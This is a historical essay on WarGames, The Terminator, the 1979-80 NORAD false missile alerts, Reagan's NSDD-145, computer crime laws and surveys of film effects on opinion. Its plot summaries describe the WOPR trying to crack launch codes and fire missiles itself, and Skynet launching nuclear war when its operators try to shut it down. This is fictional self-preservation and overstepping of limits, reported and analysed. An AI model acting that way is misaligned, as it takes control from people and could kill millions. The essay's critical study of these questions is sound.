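# WarGames, The Terminator and fears of computer-controlled nuclear weapons since the 1980s

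## The two films and the false missile alarms that preceded them

*WarGames* (1983) and *The Terminator* (1984) are American films about computers that gain control of nuclear weapons. In John Badham's *WarGames*, a teenager dials into a military computer called the WOPR, starts what he thinks is a video game, and nearly sets off a nuclear war. In James Cameron's *The Terminator*, a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war against humanity and later sends a robot assassin from 2029 back to Los Angeles in 1984 to kill the mother of the man who will lead the survivors. People who cite the films tend to claim that they changed government policy, that they changed public opinion, or that they describe the danger correctly. These claims are easy to confuse but need different evidence, because a film can alarm a government even if it describes the danger incorrectly.

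In 1979 and 1980, a few years before the films appeared, American warning computers produced several false alerts of an attack. *WarGames* opened on 3 June 1983, by coincidence exactly three years after one of the worst of them.

### Warning time around 1980

Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures, sensors and computers through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States, detection was the job of NORAD, a joint US and Canadian command with its computers inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated the system, describes how it worked. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor soon after launch, and ground radars detected the missile itself some minutes later. Because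 heat and radar echoes are different physical effects, each kind of sensor served as a check on the other.

A Soviet land-based missile would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States. One fired from a submarine off the coast would have taken less, and could have destroyed command posts before anyone had given an order. Officers also had to assess the data and get the president on the telephone. Robert Gates, who served on President Carter's National Security Council staff and later headed the CIA, wrote in his memoir that this left three to seven minutes for the decision. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) includes the passage. William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, wrote in June 1980 of "the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

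Those minutes mattered because of launch on warning, which meant firing missiles when sensors reported an attack, before any warhead had landed. Launching this early would get the missiles away before an enemy could destroy them in their silos, but a false alert that stayed convincing for long enough could itself start the war. Missiles, unlike bombers, cannot be recalled. Odom, in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, compared the American war plan with the German and Russian plans of 1914, which "could not be reversed once commenced".

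Doubtful signals were routine. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 occasions in 1979, and 69 more in the first half of 1980, when duty officers held a "missile display conference" over a possible threat to North America. The next level up, the threat assessment conference, brought in senior commanders and was held four times in those eighteen months. The missile attack conference, which would bring in the president, had never been held.

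### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a mass Soviet attack. The same picture appeared at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles from Nebraska, and at the Pentagon's command centre. NORAD launched ten fighters. The president's emergency command plane took off from Andrews Air Force Base without him.

Staff were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated attack appeared on the live warning display. Nobody could explain how, and NORAD's commander later conceded that the "precise mode of failure could not be replicated". NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not received the money. Reporters, working from Pentagon briefings, wrote that someone at NORAD had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion.

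Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote Carter an explanation, which Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed to Brzezinski. The NORAD display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but working radars and satellites had detected none. Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed the mismatch within a minute and that the conference dismissed the attack in under six. He added that no nuclear-armed aircraft had moved and no nuclear force had gone to a higher state of alert. This contradicts a common version of the story, given by Kimball (2019) in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, in which American bombers and missiles went "on full alert". Brown's memorandum is much closer to the event, though he also had a reason to reassure. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after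 the screens showed 1,400 missiles, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's timing.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read the news reports and wrote privately to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The US government replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the reply was insulting. He also pointed out to other US officials that false alerts of this kind were "not a rare occurrence".

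### Zeros into twos

The alerts of June 1980 had a different cause, a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD kept its lines to the other command posts open by constantly sending filler messages, which had the same format as a real attack warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip was in a multiplexer, the device that put the messages together, and it began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos, so 000 missiles became 002 or 200. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and did not show the false numbers, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending to the other command posts.

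At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon reached 200. SAC's duty controller ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines. SAC called NORAD, where staff could see no missiles. The screen cleared, then filled again, this time with land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first warning, the Pentagon's display also began to show 200 missiles, and a little later it showed 220 that had supposedly already landed, as Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The emergency command plane at Andrews taxied into position and stopped there. Its counterpart in the Pacific took off after NORAD had declared the warning false.

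Technicians added a software trap for the error and reran the computers in the same configuration to find its source. The error recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, but the trap missed it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

People recognised the fault in much the same way both times. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers saw that the sensors had detected nothing and that the numbers followed no pattern a real attack would produce and differed at each command post. Richard DeLauer, a Pentagon under secretary, took a duplicate of the failed circuit board to the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Government Operations' *Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's (NORAD's) Attack Warning Systems* (1981). He testified that the chip on it was "the culprit" and that the main computer had done its job. However, Brown reported to Carter in July 1980 that NORAD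 could not get the suspect circuit to fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

The repairs were sensible. Filler messages no longer resembled attack warnings, and NORAD got a display of its own outgoing traffic. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, also describes a separate site for testing software. The GAO later put the cost at over $16 million.

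### The call to Brzezinski

In the best-known story from these alerts, which Gates heard from Brzezinski, Odom called Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed nothing.

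For years writers dated the false-alarm call to 9 November 1979. The National Security Archive did so in 2012, as did Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association in an essay that Inter Press Service published as *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). After the Archive published newly declassified documents in 2020, Kimball revised his essay. It now dates the call to 3 June 1980 but still blames the simulation software involved in the November alarm.

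The documents do not settle the matter. The hour suits June. So does the figure of 2,200, which is the sort of number that stray twos among zeros would make. The 250 suits it less well, and the exercise tapes in Gates's version belong to November. Odom did follow the Pentagon's conference call on 3 June, and the National Security Archive quotes his one-word verdict: "Eerie". But Brzezinski, in *Missile Warning Incident*, wrote to Carter about the alert a day later, answered two questions from the president, and made no mention of a call in the night. (He may have told Carter in person, so the silence proves little.)

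One night call from the period is firmly documented. Odom received it at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, when the Pentagon told him that radar showed a submarine-launched missile coming down off Oregon. He listened to NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system and wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", as he told Brzezinski that morning in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979). The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom added that he could have put Brzezinski and the president on the line instantly, which means that he had not. Brzezinski may have received a call himself on another night, but the claim that he came within a minute of recommending retaliation rests on a secondhand account of his recollection and is poor evidence of how close the alerts came to war.

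### "Human safeguards" and their critics

On 7 June 1980 Brown privately told Carter that the failures "weaken further my confidence in the computer system" and that he thought the situation "very serious". He wanted officials to be "brutally honest internally" and to make their repairs "with a minimum of publicity". He trusted the people who read the screens. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) called them "human safeguards" and promised that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on ambiguous computer data. In *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980), a State Department official, compared the computer to a burglar alarm and said it had no direct part in any decision to retaliate.

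The record mostly supports Brown on the alerts that happened. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not come close to unleashing nuclear war. But they noticed an "air of confusion" once officers knew the data were wrong, and wondered whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. The GAO was harsher in later testimony, judging that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

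Two scholars doubted that the safeguards' past success meant there was "no chance" of accidental war. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the outcome had depended on circumstances. If the false attack had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis, more nervous officers might have launched the bombers or done worse. Sagan treats the alerts as "normal accidents", the kind that complex organisations naturally produce, and thinks that blaming a chip or a careless operator kept officials from learning much. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, worried about an option to launch while under attack, which planners had added to the war plans in the late 1970s. He thought it weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation that an attack was really in progress. Brown's officers rightly doubted their screens, but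 the plan gave them and the president less and less time to do so.

Soviet designers went further towards automation. They feared that an American strike would kill the leadership before it could order a reply, so they built a system called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. If contact with the leaders was lost and sensors detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch command rockets, which would transmit firing orders to the missiles in their silos. People still had to act before the missiles could launch, but the decision would fall to those few officers during a nuclear attack. Outsiders learned of Perimeter only in 1993, when Blair described it in the *New York Times*, so the films' writers could not have known about it when they made *WarGames* and *The Terminator*.

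### *WarGames*

*WarGames* starts from the opposite worry to Brown's, that the humans will fail. Two officers in a missile silo receive an order to launch, not knowing it is a drill, and one of them will not turn his key until he has spoken to somebody on the telephone. After more than a fifth of the crews tested fail to fire, John McKittrick, who runs the WOPR, a NORAD computer that constantly simulates nuclear wars, persuades the government to "take the men out of the loop" and give the computer control of the missile force.

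In WarGames, David Lightman, a Seattle schoolboy looking for unreleased video games, uses his home computer to dial every number in a Californian town and reaches NORAD's WOPR computer. He guesses the password left behind by its designer, Stephen Falken, picks a game called Global Thermonuclear War, and chooses the Soviet side. Missiles appear on NORAD's screens. The staff soon trace them to a simulation, much as NORAD's real staff had done in 1979, and David hangs up, but the program goes on playing. When he asks whether this is a game or real, it answers, "What's the difference?"

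The WOPR then fills the screens with Soviet bombers, submarines and a full missile strike. Falken convinces the commander, General Beringer, that the strike is an illusion. Beringer holds fire, the supposed moment of impact passes, and the bases that were supposed to have been hit answer their telephones. The WOPR then starts guessing the launch codes so that it can fire the missiles itself. McKittrick explains that nobody can unplug it because the computers in the silos would interpret a shutdown as the destruction of NORAD and launch. David sets the program to play noughts and crosses against itself, and every game ends in a draw. It then runs through its nuclear war plans, finds no winner in any of them, and gives up: "A strange game. The only winning move is not to play."

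Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes began the WarGames script in 1979 as a story about a dying scientist, modelled on Stephen Hawking, and a gifted, difficult boy who might succeed him. They added hackers and missiles as they did their research. They visited Cheyenne Mountain and based General Beringer on James Hartinger, the NORAD commander who had reported to the Air Force on the November 1979 alert.

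Earlier films had already shown machines in control of nuclear weapons. In Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine that responds automatically to any nuclear attack and that nobody can switch off. The Soviets have not told the Americans about it, so it deters no one. *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), based on a novel by D. F. Jones, is closer to Skynet. The United States gives a sealed computer control of its missiles, and the computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart. The two computers then fire missiles to make humans obey.

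### *The Terminator*

James Cameron's The Terminator (1984) spends little time on its nuclear war. Cameron got the idea for the film from a feverish dream in Rome, in which a metal torso dragged itself out of a fire, and the war is there mainly to explain where such a thing might come from. The writer Harlan Ellison claimed that the film borrowed from his television scripts, and won an acknowledgement in the credits. Most of what the film reveals about Skynet's motives comes in one short speech by Kyle Reese, the soldier who has followed the assassin back in time. He says the defence computers were "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all". They became "a new order of intelligence", which saw all people as a threat and "decided our fate in a microsecond".

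The first film gives Skynet a motive but hardly any history. A reprogrammed Terminator fills this in during *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991). Cyberdyne's computers first fly unmanned stealth bombers, with a perfect record. Congress then funds Skynet, and "human decisions are removed from strategic defense". The system learns fast and becomes self-aware, and its operators panic and "try to pull the plug". Skynet responds by firing American missiles at Russia, because it knows that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. It is therefore reacting to an attempt to switch it off, whereas in the first film it simply judges humanity a threat.

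### Who made the mistake, and who could stop it

In June 1980 a chip put wrong digits into a message, so people saw bad data even though the sensors and the main computer had correctly registered no attack. Only a person could have judged that the country was under attack, and the duty officers had a second source of data and a telephone. They could stop the process at every stage, and did. Sagan and Blair doubted that people would always have the time and the calm to catch such an error.

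*WarGames* contains that failure too, when Beringer's screens fill with missiles that do not exist and a telephone call reveals the error. But the WOPR does more than pass on bad digits. It treats a simulation as an attack to be fought and won, and it can launch real missiles. People can avoid acting on the false alarm by refusing to believe the screens, but they cannot keep the machine from acting on its own mistake, because the officers who might have refused to turn a key have been removed and unplugging the computer would trigger a launch. The WOPR stops only when its own calculation changes, which David can prompt but not force.

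Neither *The Terminator* nor *Terminator 2* suggests that Skynet acted on false data, such as a misread sensor or a game mistaken for a war. In *Terminator 2*, it correctly understands that its operators want to shut it down and chooses to attack, so their one attempt to stop it sets off the war. Brown's human safeguard, an officer who compares two screens and sees that they disagree, would not have helped against Skynet because the screens would have agreed.

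## WarGames in the official record of US policy

The claim that *WarGames* changed government policy begins with Ronald Reagan, who watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the night after it opened. Lawrence Lasker, one of its two writers, had arranged the screening. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, he recalls that the Reagans had been regular dinner guests of his parents, and that he rang Nancy Reagan's office after spotting her in a motorcade on the Santa Monica freeway.

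On 8 June Reagan met his national security advisers and sixteen members of Congress to discuss arms negotiations with the Soviet Union. He put down his index cards and told them the plot of the film. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey replied a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think". Fifteen months of memos and studies followed, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), a classified order on the security of computers and communications.

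The journalist Fred Kaplan gives this account in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016), drawing on interviews with participants and papers in the Reagan Library. The early dates are well supported. Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who was in the room at Camp David, also remembers the screening on 4 June and says that Reagan later brought the film up with members of Congress. Vessey's reply is harder to check. Kaplan does not say in the article whether it came from a document or from somebody's memory three decades later, and the retelling in New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) relies on his book.

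It is also unclear what Reagan was asking. "Something like this" could mean a schoolboy breaking into a military computer, or a computer nearly starting a war. Nancy Reagan had asked almost the same question when the film ended, and Weinberg took her to mean a malfunction that nearly led to nuclear disaster. Kaplan thinks the president meant the break-in, and the Pentagon understood him the same way. Vessey's staff sent the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had been an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham knew that the NSA had long been getting into Soviet and Chinese systems, and he reasoned that both countries could one day do the same to American ones. This was a good answer to a question about hackers, but it did not address whether a computer should control missiles.

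### The directive and the NSA

The order Reagan signed was about protecting information. A late draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, describes computers and communications lines as "highly susceptible to interception" and warns that foreign nations were already exploiting them extensively. Under the draft, a steering group of senior officials would oversee the policy and the Secretary of Defense would carry it out. The director of the NSA, as "National Manager", would do most of the work, examining government systems for weaknesses, approving security standards and reviewing each department's planned spending.

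The NSA's role was contentious because the law barred the agency from spying on Americans, and the directive gave it a say over information that was sensitive but not secret, some of it in private hands. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat and civil libertarian, pushed the Computer Security Act of 1987 through Congress to override the arrangement. The act gave a civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards, the job of setting standards for the government's unclassified computers.

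Kaplan writes that the directive put the NSA in charge of securing every computer in the country, including business and personal ones. But under the draft, officials could only encourage and assist companies, not compel them, and the NSA could not examine another department's facilities without the consent of that department's head. Brooks still had reason to worry, because in October 1986 the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) set rules for ordinary federal records under a directive that gave a large role to an intelligence agency. The quarrel was mainly about who should be in charge. GAO's *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) observed that NSDD-145 already addressed much of what the bill was meant to do.

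### Computer security before the film

The people who answered Reagan had worried about this for years. In April 1967 Willis Ware, who headed computer science at the RAND Corporation, a think tank in California, warned that once many users could reach a computer from unprotected places, a skilled intruder could browse its files. Ware later advised the writers of *WarGames*. When they doubted that anyone could dial into NORAD, he told them that officers who wanted to work from home at weekends left a way in. Ware was also a friend of Latham's, and his view was part of what Latham passed on when he told Vessey that the problem was real.

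By 1983, others shared Ware's concern about computer security. The Pentagon had set up a Computer Security Center in 1981, and the Congressional Research Service finished a 241-page survey of the subject in February 1983, four months before the film opened.

NSDD-145 began as a revision of PD-24, President Carter's 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. According to a CIA routing sheet of 7 September 1983, filed with a first draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), Ken de Graffenreid of the National Security Council staff had convened a small working group, which first met on 29 August and worked from an NSA draft. The CIA officer who wrote the sheet noted that adding computers significantly changed the directive's scope and that the NSA's new role was controversial. He did not mention *WarGames* or a question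 from President Reagan.

This fits Kaplan's account in one important respect, since computers were the new element and the group met less than three months after Reagan spoke to Vessey. The account fits less well with what followed, when the CIA's deputy director had computers removed from the draft altogether. In February 1984 his colleagues learned that the NSA had written another version containing "all the things we were against", according to a file of CIA (1983) letters and notes. If officials saw the directive as the answer to Reagan's question about computers, it is odd that one agency could have them removed, even for a time. The NSA's wish for a larger role explains the drafts at least as well as the film does. PD-24 also had known faults, and the GAO had criticised it for not clearly dividing responsibilities between the NSA and the Department of Commerce.

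The president's interest must have helped Latham and the NSA, and it may have brought the revision forward. Kaplan establishes that the revision followed the president's interest and that the same officials handled both, but the papers do not show that the film caused the revision.

### The 414s

Stephanie Schulte, a communication scholar, describes a "media panic" in which every major American news organisation asked officials the same question as Reagan, whether the plot could really happen. *Is this a game, or is it real?* quotes her account. Some coverage was calmer. A television programme from late 1983, which *Computer Chronicles Revisited, Part 7* summarises, opened with the film, but its presenter told viewers that computer security was usually about duller things, such as stolen money and information.

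That summer the press also covered real hackers, including the 414s, a group of young people from Milwaukee named after their telephone area code. They had entered computers at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, the Sloan-Kettering cancer hospital in New York and elsewhere. The Harvard Crimson (1984) reported that the hospital's intruders got in eighty times, read patients' records and at least twice shut down the system that planned and monitored treatment. They also made the computer respond to "Joshua", the password from *WarGames*. At Los Alamos, hackers created an account with the same name so that they could return.

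The film plainly influenced how these teenagers signed their work, but it is less likely to have taught them how to break into computers. They got into Los Alamos because nobody there had changed a password printed in the manufacturer's manual, which they could have found without seeing the film. Teenage break-ins also predated the film. In 1980 the FBI traced a group of New York middle-school children who had used their school's computer to enter more than twenty others and had destroyed a Canadian firm's billing and inventory figures.

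### The hearings of 1983

Congress took up the film within six weeks of its release. On 14 July, at the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Small Business's *Small Business Computer Crime Prevention Act* (1983), Ron Wyden of Oregon said that anyone who had seen it knew that computer infiltration was "no game at all". His bill would set up a task force to study computer crime against small firms. His best example involved a company insider, unlike the film's teenage hacker, David Lightman. A dismissed employee had programmed his company's computer so that, six months after he left, it would cancel the record of what customers owed. The firm could not collect its debts and closed.

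The hearings people usually connect with the film took place before a House science subcommittee on 26 September and 17 and 24 October 1983. Members watched a clip from *WarGames*. Their first witness was Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of the 414s. A congressman asked when he had first questioned the ethics of what he was doing, and Patrick answered, "Once the FBI knocked at my door." He also told the members that common sense about passwords would stop most intruders.

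The subcommittee did not conclude that boys like Patrick were the main danger. In the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), its report of April 1984, it found that the news media "consistently" focused on hackers while the greatest threat came from personnel with authorised access. Ware had testified that most known computer crime was the work of people inside the system who knew enough to exploit it. The FBI had prepared similar testimony, which survives in the White House file Roberts (1983), in *Computer Crime (1 of 2)*, kept by the lawyer John Roberts, now chief justice. The bureau had seen no dramatic rise in computer crime, and in most of its cases the culprit had permission to use the machine. (It also admitted that it did not count such crimes separately, so its impression of the trend is worth only so much.)

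The subcommittee recommended a national commission, better training and stricter clearance of staff who handled sensitive data. None of its nine sets of findings concerns a computer's authority to fire weapons. NSDD-145 followed five months later, and GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) judged it to be in line with the main thrust of the subcommittee's recommendations.

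### The computer crime laws

Alper (2014), in *Can Our Kids Hack It With Computers?*, summarises Schulte's argument that *WarGames* largely provided the impetus and the framework for the hearings that led to the first federal computer crime law in 1984. The claim about the framework is easier to defend than the claim about the impetus, because Congress had been examining computer crime for about a decade. The hearing recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) took place on 23 September 1982, more than eight months before the film opened. The Reagan administration was in no hurry to legislate. In November 1983 the Justice Department asked Congress to take computer fraud out of a credit card bill because it had not yet decided whether a specific law was desirable or what it should cover.

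The film appears in the legislative record of the 1984 law. The House committee that reported the original bill called *WarGames* "a realistic representation of the automatic dialing and access capabilities of the personal computer", according to Wikipedia's article *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*. The quotation covers only David's use of a modem in his bedroom, though it is often taken as official praise for the whole film. The law that passed made it a felony to obtain classified information from a computer without authorisation. It also created lesser offences for prying into financial records and trespassing in government computers.

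Two years later, *WarGames* no longer appears in *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986), the Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the law that replaced the 1984 version. The committee relied on an American Bar Association survey, in which more than half of 283 organisations reported some form of computer crime, and on the case of the 414s, the hackers who broke into Sloan-Kettering. It was troubled that the group could have altered cancer patients' radiation doses. The bill normally required $1,000 of damage before tampering with data became a felony, but the committee waived that minimum for medical records, citing the Sloan-Kettering case. This exception came from the hospital break-in, not from the hackers' fondness for *WarGames*.

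### Machines that decide

David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the screenwriters, claims the film had a larger effect, saying in MEL Magazine that after Reagan saw it the government "put more humans in the loop". Neither NSDD-145 nor the computer crime laws did this. They dealt with a stranger getting into a computer, as happens in the first act of *WarGames*, and did not address the decision in the film to take officers out of the missile silos. Weinberg denies that films changed Reagan's nuclear policy, but thinks this one reinforced the president's wish to be rid of nuclear weapons.

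People outside Hollywood also worried about automation. Lasker recalled that James Hartinger, the model for General Beringer, told the writers that the Defense Department was always pressing him to "get humans out of the loop" so that he could move faster. This recollection is consistent with Odom's and Blair's earlier concerns about shrinking decision times.

The public argument about computer control came with missile defence. In March 1983 Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against Soviet missiles that critics called "Star Wars". The shield would work best if it hit the missiles within minutes of launch, while their engines were still burning. That October DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, published its Strategic Computing plan for military artificial intelligence, and acknowledged that a defence against nuclear missiles would probably have to rely almost completely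 on automated systems. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that computer scientists in Palo Alto had founded out of concern about nuclear war, attacked the plan. Its members argued that such programs fail in situations their designers did not foresee, and that many such situations would arise in a war.

Senators on the Foreign Relations Committee pressed the point in April 1984. When officials explained how little time there would be to react, Paul Tsongas suggested running R2-D2 for president and asked whether anyone had told Reagan that he was out of the decision. George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, said he certainly had not told him. Senator Joseph Biden was unimpressed when the head of DARPA speculated that technology might stop a president from making a mistake. Tsongas's joke referred to *Star Wars*, the film that had given the programme its nickname,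 not to *WarGames*.

The most serious objection came from David Parnas, a software engineer, and had nothing to do with films. He resigned in June 1985 from a panel advising the programme on its computers, and explained why in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). Programmers make large programs reliable by running them in real use and correcting the mistakes that turn up. Nobody could do that with missile-defence software, because only a Soviet attack would provide the real conditions. The designers would not know in advance what the Soviet warheads and decoys looked like, and the battle would be over before anyone could repair a fault. The panel he had left, the Eastport Study Group, replied that December that the software was feasible if designers split the defence into loosely connected parts that could work separately. This would make each program simpler and easier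 to test, but it would not provide the realistic trial of the whole system that Parnas thought essential.

Unlike the WOPR, a shield of this kind fires at missiles rather than cities. A false alarm would not in itself have started a nuclear war, but Soviet commanders might have mistaken the sudden firing of American weapons for the start of one.

### "We do not have a WOPR"

In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the successor to SAC, said that AI would "enhance our decision-making capabilities". Critics on social media took him to mean that a computer would decide on nuclear war, though he had called in the same speech for keeping a human decision in the loop. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* (2024) reported that he returned to the subject on 19 November, saying "We do not have a WOPR in STRATCOM headquarters", a reference to the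 computer in *WarGames*, and that there never would be one.

A few days earlier Biden, by then president, had met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Peru. According to the White House, both accepted that there should be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The two governments announced no way to verify compliance. In December 2024 Congress included a similar statement of policy, with no penalty attached, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. Under that policy, the use of AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision.

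Cotton's promise covers only the launch decision. He wants software to sort the terabytes of intelligence his staff cannot get through, track the state of his forces and help him give the president options in minutes instead of hours. Officers recognized the false attack warning of June 1980 because their screens showed conflicting information. If the same software prepares everything on the screens, a person may still give the order but be much less likely to notice that the attack is not real.

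## What surveys and experiments show about the effect of such films

Nobody seems to have published a controlled study of whether *WarGames* or *The Terminator* changed people's opinions. Such a study would need two groups who are alike except that one has seen the film. The most reliable way to get them is to choose at random who watches. Otherwise, researchers can question viewers and non-viewers before and after the film and check whether the viewers' answers changed more. Either kind of study would be hard to run now, because many people who have never watched *The Terminator* know its story from jokes, headlines and sequels.

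The closest evidence from the period is about *The Day After*, a television film that ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983, five months after *WarGames* opened. It follows people in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear missile attack, in a war that grows out of a crisis in Germany rather than a computer fault. It was easier to study than a cinema film because about 100 million people watched it on one evening and researchers knew the date in advance.

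### *The Day After*

Both sides of the argument over nuclear weapons expected the broadcast to change minds. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, under which both superpowers would stop adding to their arsenals, organised viewing parties. One activist boasted that ABC was "doing a $7 million advertising job for our issue". The publisher of the conservative *National Review* predicted "an ignorant public hysteria". Anti-nuclear doctors cleared their appointments for the next day to help distressed viewers, but the helplines stayed mostly quiet (Overpeck, 2012, *‘Remember! It's Only a Movie!’*).

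Opinion on policy hardly moved. In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) ran random nationwide telephone surveys before and after the broadcast, on the same evening, and found that the broadcast did not transform views of armaments or nuclear war. The one surprising shift was in President Reagan's favour, which they attributed to people rallying behind their leader. Overpeck also cites a George Washington University poll in which support for the freeze stayed the same. This may well be the same research, since William Adams, one of Crossen's co-authors, worked at that university.

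As soon as the film ended, ABC interviewed Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, who said that the horror of nuclear war was the reason for American policy. Some people who answered the later survey may have been reacting to Shultz as well as to the film, which could help explain Reagan's gain. The freeze had little room to gain support, because polls in 1982 had already found as many as eight in ten Americans in favour of it.

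Other researchers asked about feelings and expectations and got a different result. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. After the broadcast, they thought about nuclear war more, rated their chances of surviving it lower, and wanted less to survive it. They felt less able to help prevent a nuclear war but were more likely to say they intended to try.

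Many of these changes appeared across the whole sample, including people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak thought that the publicity around it had contributed. That is plausible, but other news could also have caused changes shared by viewers and non-viewers. Powell's master's thesis describes how Carl Sagan and other scientists were campaigning in the press at the time, warning that a nuclear war would freeze the world's crops. The intention to act rose most among viewers, which is better evidence that the film itself had an effect, though people who intend to join a protest may not do so.

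These findings are compatible, because a film can make people think about nuclear war without changing what they want the government to do. A television news programme followed two families through the broadcast, one that supported nuclear deterrence and one that wanted a freeze. Both thought the film argued against deterrence. The family that supported deterrence called it propaganda, the other called it a slap in the face for the complacent, and neither changed its position.

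Steyaert (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, tested 63 undergraduates before and after they watched the film and also questioned 316 students who had not seen it. The viewers became more negative about nuclear weapons but no more favourable towards nuclear war. The non-viewers did become more favourable towards nuclear war, possibly because the publicity had made them think about it without seeing the film's images. The result is fragile because there were so few viewers. If it is right, the film partly worked by preventing this change in the people who watched it, an effect that a survey of viewers alone would have missed.

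Adams found just as little change in opinion in 1987, after the television series *Amerika*, in which Soviet occupation troops travel under a United Nations flag. The Washington think tank EPPC (1987) reported that before the series 49 per cent of his sample thought the UN was doing a good job, and that afterwards 50 per cent of those he polled again thought so.

The makers of *The Day After* set out to shock the country, and the film reached close to half of it in one night. If it barely changed opinion on policy, the claim that *WarGames* did so needs direct evidence, and there is none. *WarGames* may still have had an effect, since it raised a more specific worry than *The Day After* did. Even after *The Day After*, some pupils at a Maryland high school told reporters that they doubted the safeguards against an accidental war.

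### "Killer robots" and the people who watch them

Research on *The Terminator* itself comes from a later dispute over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. Campaigners who want to ban them call them "killer robots". In 2013 Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, surveyed 1,000 Americans about them through the polling firm YouGov. She found that 55 per cent of respondents opposed the weapons and 53 per cent supported a campaign for a ban. Nearly 40 per cent of respondents were "strongly opposed". Opposition was strongest on the far left and the far right, according to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*.

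Critics accused the campaign of using Hollywood imagery to frighten people, so Carpenter tested whether the label affected survey answers. In one question, half the sample read about "lethal robots" and the other half about "robotic weapons." Another question compared "killer robots" with "autonomous weapons" in the same way. She reported in Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, that the wording made almost no difference. With 500 people in each half, chance could produce a gap of about six percentage points, so her test rules out a large effect but not a small one.

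Carpenter also asked people which films they had seen. Half the sample answered this before the questions about weapons and half afterwards, to test whether being reminded of the films changed their answers, an effect known as priming. She reported in *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014) that neither having seen *The Terminator* nor being reminded of it significantly affected support for the weapons.

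Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young published a fuller analysis in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018, and summarised it for Good Authority. They too used a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and a list of hit films and series, and half the sample answered the film questions first. The design is so similar to that of the 2013 survey that both may use the same responses, in which case they are one piece of evidence. Again, neither using the words "killer robots" nor asking the film questions first had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the most devoted fans were even more opposed if they had answered the film questions first.

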